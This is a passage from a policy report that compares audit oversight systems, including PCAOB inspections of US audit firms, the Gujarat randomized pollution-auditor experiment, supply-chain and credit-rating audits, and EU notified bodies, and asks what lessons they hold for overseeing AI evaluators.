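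| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Big Four plus BDO and Grant Thornton | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with yearly inspections | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |

Fault rates vary widely between firms. In 2025 they were 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC, 13% for KPMG, 33% for Grant Thornton and 34% for BDO, according to Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). Brokerage audits were worse still. Inspectors found faults in 66% of those they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

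A deficiency does not prove that the client's accounts were wrong. If a company reports $50 million of goods in its warehouses and the auditor accepts this without checking a count, inspectors would record a deficiency even if the figure was correct. Deficiency rates also don't describe the average audit, because inspectors focus on audits that are more likely to have problems.

CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) adds that 39 of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 had deficiencies, but only one led to a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The CAQ represents audit firms and has an obvious interest in making deficiencies sound harmless, though its point is fair. However, a restatement happens only if somebody discovers the error, and an auditor who never counted the goods is unlikely to find it. The small number of restatements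 is therefore weaker evidence of good accounts than it looks.

### Are the 2025 results too good?

George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for twelve years, doubts that audits by the Big Four improved this much in a single year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that their deficiency rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued, rather than the actual 8%. He puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. For EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, he puts them at 1 in 6,000.

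These odds rule out luck if the inspectors chose audits in the same way in both years, but they don't show whether auditing improved or inspections became softer. Kramer therefore looks at the dates on the reports. The Big Four's previous reports all carried the same date, but this time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May 2026, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. He thinks the most likely explanation is that some firms persuaded the board members to remove findings that the staff had proposed. He also notes that the PCAOB's chairman, the chairman's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. Neither agency has said whether the three stayed out of decisions about EY.

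Kramer admits that this is speculation about a secret process, and there is good evidence on the other side. In September 2025, months before the new chairman arrived, the acting chair told an investor group that inspectors were finding fewer flaws at the six largest firms (Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025)). EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Low rates have also occurred before, such as Deloitte's 4% in 2020.

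The figures for smaller firms, which came out after Kramer wrote, also complicate his theory. The rate at the other American firms with yearly inspections fell from 52% to 18%. Those firms lack the Big Four's political influence, so they should not have improved so much if the PCAOB had gone easy on the Big Four because of that influence. The drop could reflect a real improvement across the industry, or inspectors becoming gentler with everyone in the United States. Foreign members of the global networks got slightly worse. Listed-company audits also got worse in an international survey of regulators, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

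Some of the improvement is probably real, but outsiders can't tell how much because Sarbanes-Oxley keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections confidential. Kramer suggests that audit committees ask their auditors, who are free to answer, what changed between the draft and the final report. An approving body for AI evaluators could avoid this problem by publishing how many of its inspectors' findings it dropped or softened.

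### Do inspections improve audits?

Deficiency rates can't answer this, since the inspectors produce them. Researchers have looked for effects elsewhere, and most of what they found is encouraging.

Some foreign governments refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on their territory, even when those firms audited companies listed in New York. Lamoreaux (2016) used these refusals as a natural experiment in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. The countries that refused may have differed in other ways, but the comparison is stronger because all the companies were listed in the United States.

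Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied investors instead. PCAOB oversight began at different times for different companies, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. After it began, share prices reacted more strongly when a company announced its profits. This suggests that investors trusted the reported profits more, whether or not that trust was deserved.

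*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) comes closest to showing how inspections work. After inspectors found many faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm became more likely to report weak controls at clients whose accounts were wrong. So firms apparently improved the audits themselves, not just their paperwork.

*Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that companies had paid some attention to peer review reports when choosing an auditor, but seemed to learn little from the PCAOB's early inspection reports. Although the PCAOB was a tougher inspector, its reports gave companies less information. Peer review reports had openly discussed a firm's quality controls and given an overall verdict, while the PCAOB kept most of its criticism of those controls secret and gave no verdict.

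Together, these studies support having inspections. They mostly compare audits with and without an inspector, or before and after one arrived, so Congress can't learn from them how large the PCAOB needs to be.

### KPMG and the stolen lists

In 2015, after years of poor inspection results, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had helped run the PCAOB's inspections of the firm. He brought confidential documents, including a list of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Over the next two years, a PCAOB inspector who hoped for a job at KPMG leaked more lists through a former colleague who already worked there. KPMG staff went back over the audits on a list and improved the paperwork before the inspectors arrived.

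The scheme ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner heard that one of her audits was on the list and reported it. KPMG told the authorities and dismissed the people involved, including the head of its American audit practice. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle the case, along with a separate matter of staff cheating on internal training exams.

The prospect of a better-paid job at KPMG was enough to sway inspectors, without any cash bribe. Inspection bodies will always have trouble removing this temptation, because the firms they inspect are the main employers of people with the right skills. Sarbanes-Oxley's one-year cooling-off period applies to auditors who go to work for a client, so it didn't stop inspectors from joining a firm they had inspected. The problem is worse in AI evaluation, because developers can pay far more than any public body or non-profit.

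The leak also shows how much inspections depend on surprise, because a firm that knows which audits the inspectors will review can score well without auditing any better.

### The closure of BF Borgers

BF Borgers, a small firm in Colorado, was one of fourteen firms in 2023 with enough listed clients to need a yearly inspection. On 3 May 2024 the SEC accused the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, of fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC, staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay a total of $14 million without admitting the findings, and the SEC immediately barred both from auditing listed companies.

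Hundreds of companies lost their auditor that day. They could no longer include BF Borgers audit reports in new filings. They had to find another firm, have it review their next quarterly figures, and pay for new audits of any past years that a new filing had to cover. Donald Trump's media company, the best-known client, named a replacement within days. Companies with less money or messier accounts presumably took longer, and new auditors had good reason to be wary of them.

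This was almost as sudden as the browsers' removal of DigiNotar, though the SEC did not automatically require companies to redo reports they had already filed. A gentler cut-off would have been hard to justify because the firm had apparently faked much of its work.

It is less clear why the firm lasted so long. The SEC's accusations cover filings from January 2021 to June 2023, and PCAOB inspectors had examined the firm by the end of 2023. Inspectors who find copied papers can record a deficiency, but a firm with a very high deficiency rate may keep its registration during an investigation. This firm's clients also had no strong reason to leave, because many were tiny companies that needed a cheap signature and a careless auditor suited them.

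### Why nobody wants to lose another large firm

Authorities could close BF Borgers in a day because it was small. When the Justice Department prosecuted Andersen, a much larger firm, it caused the firm to close without fully intending to, and authorities have not wanted to repeat that outcome.

Andersen had about 85,000 employees worldwide, and very few of them had worked on Enron. More than 2,000 listed companies had to find a new auditor within months. Most went to one of the other large firms, so the Big Five became the Big Four and the market grew more concentrated. In 2005, after the firm had already collapsed, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions.

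That same year, KPMG admitted to helping wealthy clients evade taxes with fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors had a strong case, but they plainly had Andersen's collapse in mind, and they let KPMG avoid a trial by paying $456 million and accepting outside monitoring. A smaller firm with the same record might not have survived.

The Big Four now audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. Losing one would be worse than their size alone would make it, because independence rules limit which firms could replace it. Suppose a bank uses PwC as its auditor, while Deloitte designs its accounting software and EY runs its internal audits. Neither Deloitte nor EY could take over the audit at short notice, so if PwC closed, the bank could only turn to KPMG, which would have a strong bargaining position.

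Smaller firms could in principle offer large companies an alternative. Grant Thornton has announced a $5 billion purchase of its rival CBIZ that would make it the fifth largest firm, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. But in the latest inspection results, a third of Grant Thornton's inspected audits were deficient, about four times the rate at the Big Four.

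Authorities can penalize an audit firm without closing it. In 2004 an SEC judge banned EY from taking on new listed clients for six months because it had gone into business with a company it audited. Such a ban resembles the cut-off dates that browsers use, since existing clients keep their auditor but the firm is still punished. Regulators can also bar the individual partners responsible. Fines take only a small share of a Big Four firm's revenue, so it is surprising that regulators have not more often used bans on new clients, which send months of new business to the firm's competitors.

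### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its work to the SEC as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian found that it did not belong in a budget bill. Because that finding was procedural, it gives the PCAOB little protection against another attempt to abolish it.

The SEC then replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board. Erica Williams, its chair since 2022, left in July 2025, and in August the SEC advertised for applicants for all five seats (McGowan (2025), in *Audit Insider*). Demetrios Logothetis became chairman in February 2026. The last new member, Kyle Hauptman, joined on 10 August (Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB swears in new board member*). The SEC also cut the PCAOB's budget and required large staff reductions. The PCAOB has approved a $350 million budget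 for 2027, which the SEC still has to accept (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

The PCAOB still has all its legal powers to register and inspect firms, write standards and punish violations. According to *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026), it was revoking the registrations of 97 firms in November 2026, the largest mass revocation in its history. It has also divided its enforcement staff into five units, one of them for "super intelligence", or AI (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

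The way the board uses its powers is changing more. Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on whether a firm's system of quality control works, rather than on faults in individual audits. He also wants to use firms' internal assessments to decide which clients to examine more closely, and says this could lead to more inspections, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Firms know which of their clients are risky, but relying on their assessments would give them some influence over which audits are inspected, and KPMG has shown how valuable that is.

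A new quality control standard, in the version the SEC approved in November, takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The PCAOB had reopened the 2024 text because it thought some of the costs might be unnecessary. It proposed dropping several parts, including a rule that the largest firms bring in an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. This seems an odd time to propose removing an independent check on those controls if inspectors will rely on them more.

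According to Umesh, the new strategy also directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That sounds sensible for an agency with less money, but a bad audit does no visible damage until the company gets into difficulty, and by then a fine is of little use to its shareholders.

### Critics and defenders

Critics who wanted to abolish the PCAOB argue that it duplicates the SEC, which already has authority over auditors and answers more directly to elected officials. They also complain that companies pay for the PCAOB through the levy and again through higher audit fees, since auditors spend time on documents that only an inspector will read. The burden is heaviest for smaller audit firms, and some may stop auditing listed companies, which would increase concentration in the audit market.

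Defenders reply that the SEC would have to rebuild a staff of specialist inspectors on government salaries and compete with other federal programs for the money. The SEC would also need to renegotiate the agreements that let the PCAOB inspect firms in other countries. China granted full access only in 2022. The research on inspections supports the defenders, though it doesn't prove that a separate body has to carry them out.

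Investor advocates worry instead that the PCAOB will survive but stop putting much pressure on audit firms. According to Kramer, a law firm told its clients in July 2026 that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings. In August the PCAOB announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

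This third criticism is the most useful one for designing an AI counterpart of the PCAOB. Congress was responding to Enron in 2002, so it protected the PCAOB from audit firms by keeping their money out of its budget and giving most of its seats to non-accountants. It gave the PCAOB much less protection from the SEC. An administration that dislikes strict inspections can weaken them over time by replacing the board's members and shrinking its budget, without a vote in Congress.

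## What happened in Gujarat when factories stopped choosing their auditors

After Enron, Congress created an inspector for American audit firms but still let listed companies choose and pay their own auditors. In a two-year experiment, the Indian state of Gujarat stopped about half of a group of factories from choosing their pollution auditors and let the rest carry on as before. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors in the first group became far more honest and that some of the factories they audited polluted less.

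### An audit for $200

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought inspections were failing, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Most of the plants discussed here had to hire and pay a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

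The court's rules addressed conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the board every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. The board could strike off an auditor for a false report. On paper, these rules were much stricter than the White House accord.

A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Taking all the measurements at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the experiment, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all. Before the experiment began, the plants, the auditors and the board all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board didn't follow them up, but it lost.

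### The new rules

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Each plant under the new rules had to use an auditor the researchers had randomly assigned to it. The auditor's fee came from a central pool and was the same for every plant. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees, slightly more than the average cost of an honest audit. Plants under the old rules reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees.

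Engineers from local colleges then repeated a random fifth of the assigned auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew how likely these "back-checks" were but not when they would happen. In the second year, their pay also depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

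Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. This let the researchers see how much auditors misreported under each set of rules.

### How a back-check exposes a false report

The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Suppose an auditor reports 140, and ten days later the engineers measure 230 at the same chimney. The auditor's reading is 90 too low. To compare different pollutants, the researchers divided each gap by the standard deviation of the engineers' readings. If that is 100, the auditor's score is

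(140 − 230) / 100 = −0.9

A single gap proves little, because the plant may have run its boiler harder on the second day. But an honest auditor's readings should be too high about as often as too low. If the engineers check five of the auditor's plants and find gaps of +30, −40, +20, −25 and +10, the average is −1, which is no cause for concern. If the gaps are −90, −60, −75, −20 and −80, the average is −65, and the auditor is probably inventing readings or taking them badly.

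Plants could have cleaned up for the auditors, who arranged their visits in advance, but not for the engineers, who came unannounced. This more innocent explanation wouldn't account for why one auditor looked much worse than the others, because all of them arranged their visits in advance.

Checking a fifth of the readings is enough to make lying risky. An auditor who invents readings on ten visits, each with a one-in-five chance of a back-check, has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of avoiding a back-check every time.

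### More honest reports and less pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

| Particulate readings just below the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
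| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80% but didn't eliminate them, as the 39% in the table shows.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned them to than at plants that had chosen them, so the new rules didn't just attract more honest firms. All these firms held the board's certificate, yet the same firm could be fairly honest at one factory and much less so at another. This matters for any approving body that puts most of its effort into deciding which firms to admit.

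About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the plants' actual emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the plants had a history of violations.

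The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board usually threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off. It rarely did either to a plant slightly over the limit. Honest reports apparently reduced pollution only where the board was likely to act on them.

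The researchers estimate the cost of the new rules at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Four changes at once

The experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment, back-checks and the accuracy bonus each contributed to the improvement. The researchers introduced them together because they had too few plants to test each one separately.

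Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers gave it to all the assigned auditors at once, so something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised engineers might turn up there too.

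Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. I find this argument convincing, but it isn't an experimental result. An approving body that copied only random assignment shouldn't expect an 80% fall in false reports.

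Gujarat's board adopted most of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, in 2012 the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academics, but it didn't apply them until January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with the reform.

Rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) now require environmental auditors to be assigned at random nationwide. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, so the company under audit could still pay the auditor directly. They also mention audits assigned by a project's owner, so it is unclear whether owners still have some choice of auditor.

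### Who pays for supply-chain audits

Clothing and electronics brands often have auditors check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In 2012 a factory in Pakistan passed such an audit a few weeks before a fire killed hundreds of its workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined 16,795 audits by one large auditing company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries.

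Auditors found 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, or 5.9 instead of 6.5 in an average audit. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so the difference wasn't just due to better factories paying for themselves. But nobody repeated these audits, so the true number of violations is unknown. A factory might have been in better shape in the years when it paid, though the researchers' interviews suggest this is unlikely, because the brands usually decided who would pay and didn't base the decision on a factory's record.

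The effect is much smaller than in Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things. Even when the factory paid, the auditing company presumably knew that a brand would read the report and might take its business elsewhere after a scandal. In Gujarat, the main reader was a regulator that had largely given up on the reports.

The number of violations found also varied with who was on the audit team. Teams found 4% fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before. Compared with all-male teams, all-female teams found about 6% more and mixed teams about 7% more. Auditors with more in-house training also found more, while a graduate degree made no clear difference. Yet managers at several auditing companies said they chose teams mostly by language, availability and minimum training. A body that approves whole auditing companies could easily miss these differences between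 teams.

The payment result also suggests that how auditing companies compete depends on who pays them. A company can win business from factories by finding fewer violations, but it has more reason to compete by finding more of them when brands pay, at least if the brands really want to know.

### Competition among credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays them. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business, and many politicians hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Then a smaller agency, Fitch, went from issuing less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

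Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch grew at different rates. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch gained more market share. A typical rise in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade for roughly one company in five, or one in nine after the researchers adjusted for changes in the companies' finances.

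The ratings also became less informative. In one of the tests, when Fitch's share was small, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was large, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn think the best explanation is reputation. An agency that expects large profits for years has a lot to lose if investors stop believing its ratings. Once a competitor starts taking those profits, a good reputation is worth less, and pleasing today's customer becomes more tempting.

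However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch might have grown faster in industries that were already different. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did.

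So it is unclear whether Fitch's growth inflated ratings, but this evidence gives little support to the hope that competition would improve them. Competition may work better when someone other than the company being rated pays. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found competition helped among stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their advice.

An approving body that approves more assessors can more easily remove a bad one, but it also gives the companies being assessed more chances to find a lenient one. Assigning assessors at random would largely solve this problem, because an assessor couldn't win more work by being lenient.

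### What would carry over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth wherever the audited company hires them, though they caution that their results may not apply to other industries. For AI, central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because it works even if nobody knows the right answer to a test. One proposal is a clearinghouse that would fund AI evaluations, and California law also has a rule on fees. Setting the fee would be the hard part. One price suited the Gujarat plants, which were mostly textile factories, but AI evaluations vary enormously in cost, and an evaluator paid too little would have to do less thorough work.

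Back-checks of AI audits would be much harder. An honest audit of a textile plant cost about $800, while METR's team used roughly $400,000 of free credits, 500 times as much, in six days on the Hugging Face incident. That investigation was unusually large, and rerunning a benchmark should cost far less, but a second team would still need access to the same model, which the developer might have changed or withdrawn by then. The developer would also have to switch on that access, so a surprise check would be difficult, whereas Gujarat's engineers could arrive unannounced with their own equipment.

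Even with perfect access, a different answer from the second team wouldn't prove that the first evaluator was dishonest. As in a proficiency test, one team may just be better at drawing out what the model can do. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's could then lead evaluators to try to match the second team instead of looking for abilities that team might miss.

A cheaper back-check would re-score the records without running the model again. Evaluators could save the full transcript of every run, and another team could re-score a random fifth of them. This should catch mistakes like the one in METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4, but it wouldn't catch an evaluator who hadn't tried hard enough. For a benchmark with a fixed budget and fixed prompts, repeating the whole test would work almost as well as it did for soot.

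Random assignment needs a reasonable number of assessors. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. If only two evaluators can test a model for help with biological weapons, choosing between them at random changes very little. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex audits, but the supply-chain study suggests that auditors who keep returning to the same place may find less. An approving body could assign an evaluator for two or three years and require it to replace part of its team each year.

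Random assignment would probably improve auditors' honesty less in AI than it did in Gujarat. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have skipped the measurements, and there is no sign that the well-known AI evaluators do anything similar. A bigger worry is that developers can steer evaluators away from awkward questions, as OpenAI did when it limited METR's investigation to seven questions. Random assignment wouldn't prevent this if the developer still set the scope. In Gujarat, the audit rules set the report format and the pollutants every auditor had to measure.

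## How the European Union designates bodies to assess products and AI systems

European product law, unlike the reformed system in Gujarat, lets companies choose and pay their own assessors. Before a manufacturer can sell a pacemaker in the European Union, it needs a certificate from a notified body, an assessor that a member state has designated for particular kinds of product. Most notified bodies are private companies. The name comes from the state notifying the European Commission, the EU's executive, of its decision.

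An Italian pacemaker company can hire a Dutch notified body and then sell in all 27 member states. Poland can't insist on a second assessment by a body it trusts more. This saves the company from seeking 27 approvals, but Polish patients depend on how well the Dutch authority supervises that body. The company can also search the whole Union for a lenient notified body.

### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

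The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants and filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before sales ended in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company.

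TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never had the implants tested. The company says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished products, and that PIP systematically hid the evidence. TÜV Rheinland suspended PIP's certificates in March 2010, after the fraud was discovered.

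An auditor could have found the fraud without cutting open an implant, by comparing PIP's gel purchases with its implant sales. Suppose a company sells 100,000 implants a year, each holding 300 grams of gel. It needs at least 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only 10 tonnes of the approved brand, most of the implants must contain something else. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), PIP's actual purchases of the approved gel clearly didn't match the number of implants it sold.

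Courts disagreed over whether TÜV Rheinland should have noticed. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found it liable and ordered it to pay some 1,700 women about $3,300 each. An appeals court reversed the ruling in July 2015, and hundreds of women might have to return the money, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a German woman's case that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But a body that saw evidence of a problem had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left the conditions for liability to national law, so Taylor Wessing (2017) questioned whether the ruling had made matters more uncertain. In June 2017, Germany's highest civil court rejected the woman's claim.

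France's highest court, by contrast, threw out the 2015 decision that had cleared TÜV Rheinland, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018). In their October 2018 ruling, the judges noted that TÜV Rheinland's side had said it checked PIP's raw material records, and they reasoned that it should then have investigated further. A Paris appeals court found the company negligent in May 2021, eleven years after the fraud came out.

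A month before the October ruling, the same French court had closed the criminal case against PIP's executives and recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of their fraud (Medtech Insight, *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*, 2018). The two decisions are compatible, because TÜV Rheinland could have been both deceived and careless. But the threat of being sued probably does little to keep assessors careful if courts take a decade to settle liability and the outcome depends on the country.

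### Stricter rules and fewer assessors

A 2012 investigation added to the concern raised by PIP. Journalists from the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented hip implant, modelled on a recalled one, and found a notified body willing to approve it. About 80 bodies could certify medical devices at the time, and a manufacturer could approach any of them.

In 2013 the Commission introduced joint assessments, in which its own experts and experts from other member states help the national authority examine a notified body. This makes it harder for a country to be lenient with its own assessors. The Commission also recommended surprise visits to manufacturers. A new medical device regulation, adopted in 2017, made these visits compulsory at least once every five years and required the auditors to test samples. These changes mostly removed, at least in law, the weakness that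 PIP exploited.

Many notified bodies stopped assessing medical devices or lost their designation, and by 2017 fewer than 60 were left. Those that remained then had to apply again under the new regulation, and only about 20 had succeeded when it took effect in May 2021. Brexit had also removed the British bodies, which included some of the biggest.

Those 20 had far more work than their predecessors. The new rules moved many products into higher risk classes, and a parallel regulation required a notified body for about four in five laboratory tests, up from roughly one in ten. By October 2022, notified bodies had received around 8,100 applications under the medical device regulation and issued about 2,000 certificates. They expected to have issued 7,000 by May 2024, when the last of more than 20,000 old certificates would expire. Some manufacturers chose to stop selling devices with small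 markets, and heart specialists complained that they could no longer get certain catheters for newborn babies.

Stricter approval rules would have caused a wider shortage of devices if the EU had not extended the deadline in 2023. Most devices approved under the old rules can now stay on sale years longer than planned, until the end of 2027 or 2028 depending on their risk, if the manufacturer has applied for a new certificate.

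The joint assessments were only one cause of the shortage. The pandemic also interrupted site visits, official guidance came late, and many manufacturers submitted incomplete applications. The number of notified bodies has since recovered to about 50, which suggests that most of the shortage came from making every body reapply at once. The EU could have avoided much of it by starting the new obligations only after enough bodies had passed. In December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing several of the rules, including the five-year limit on certificates.

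### Getting designated under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also uses notified bodies. Under the current text, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), each member state has at least one notifying authority, which designates and monitors notified bodies. The state can leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body. As in accreditation, the people who assess an applicant must not be the ones who make the decision.

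An applicant must specify which types of AI it can assess, using a list of codes added in 2026. For example, emotion recognition and remote biometric identification have different codes, as do image-processing systems and generative AI. But agentic AI shares a code with every other "emerging" technology that has no code of its own, so a body designated under that code may know one of these technologies well and another hardly at all.

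If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it isn't, and the Commission settles any dispute. Two weeks is too short to investigate a foreign assessor, so the other countries will mostly rely on the accreditation. The AI Act doesn't require joint assessments, though a body that applies for AI and medical devices together would presumably go through one.

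A notified body must be independent of the provider (the company that supplies the AI system), the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Article 31* also bans consultancy that could compromise the body's judgement, and requires the body to keep enough qualified staff and to have liability insurance unless the state carries the risk. The provider still chooses and pays the body.

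A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation for the AI system. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's own tests, it must run adequate ones itself. TÜV Rheinland had no comparable duty to test PIP's implants. The notified body can also get access to the trained model, but only after other reasonable ways of checking the system have failed. After certification, the AI Act requires periodic audits but not surprise visits.

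### Monitoring and withdrawal

The notifying authority can demand any relevant document from a notified body, including the provider's documentation. Notified bodies must also tell one another when they refuse, suspend or withdraw an approval. This makes it harder for a provider that has failed with one body to apply to another without the second body knowing. The safeguard takes little effort, and a future body that approves AI evaluators could easily copy it.

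If a notified body stops meeting the requirements, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The Commission can also investigate. If it finds a failure and the member state won't act, it can withdraw the designation itself, so a government can't protect a failing assessor indefinitely.

If Germany withdraws the designation of a body that has certified forty face-recognition systems, the body has ten days to tell its customers and must withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 36*, the other certificates stay valid for nine months if the authorities in the providers' countries confirm that the systems pose no risk and another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for them. The authorities can extend this period in three-month steps, up to a limit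 of twelve months.

Like the browsers' cut-off dates, this arrangement punishes the assessor without immediately punishing its customers. But it works only if another notified body has time to take over the systems, so here too an authority could hesitate to punish an assessor if a few bodies do most of the assessments.

### Which AI systems need a notified body

Most providers of high-risk AI can assess themselves. The high-risk category includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. For example, the provider of a CV-sorting tool checks its own compliance and signs a declaration without an outside assessor.

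Biometric systems, which identify people from their faces or try to read their emotions, are the main exception to self-assessment outside regulated products. Their providers can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied European standards that cover all the requirements. Otherwise, they need a notified body. When the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

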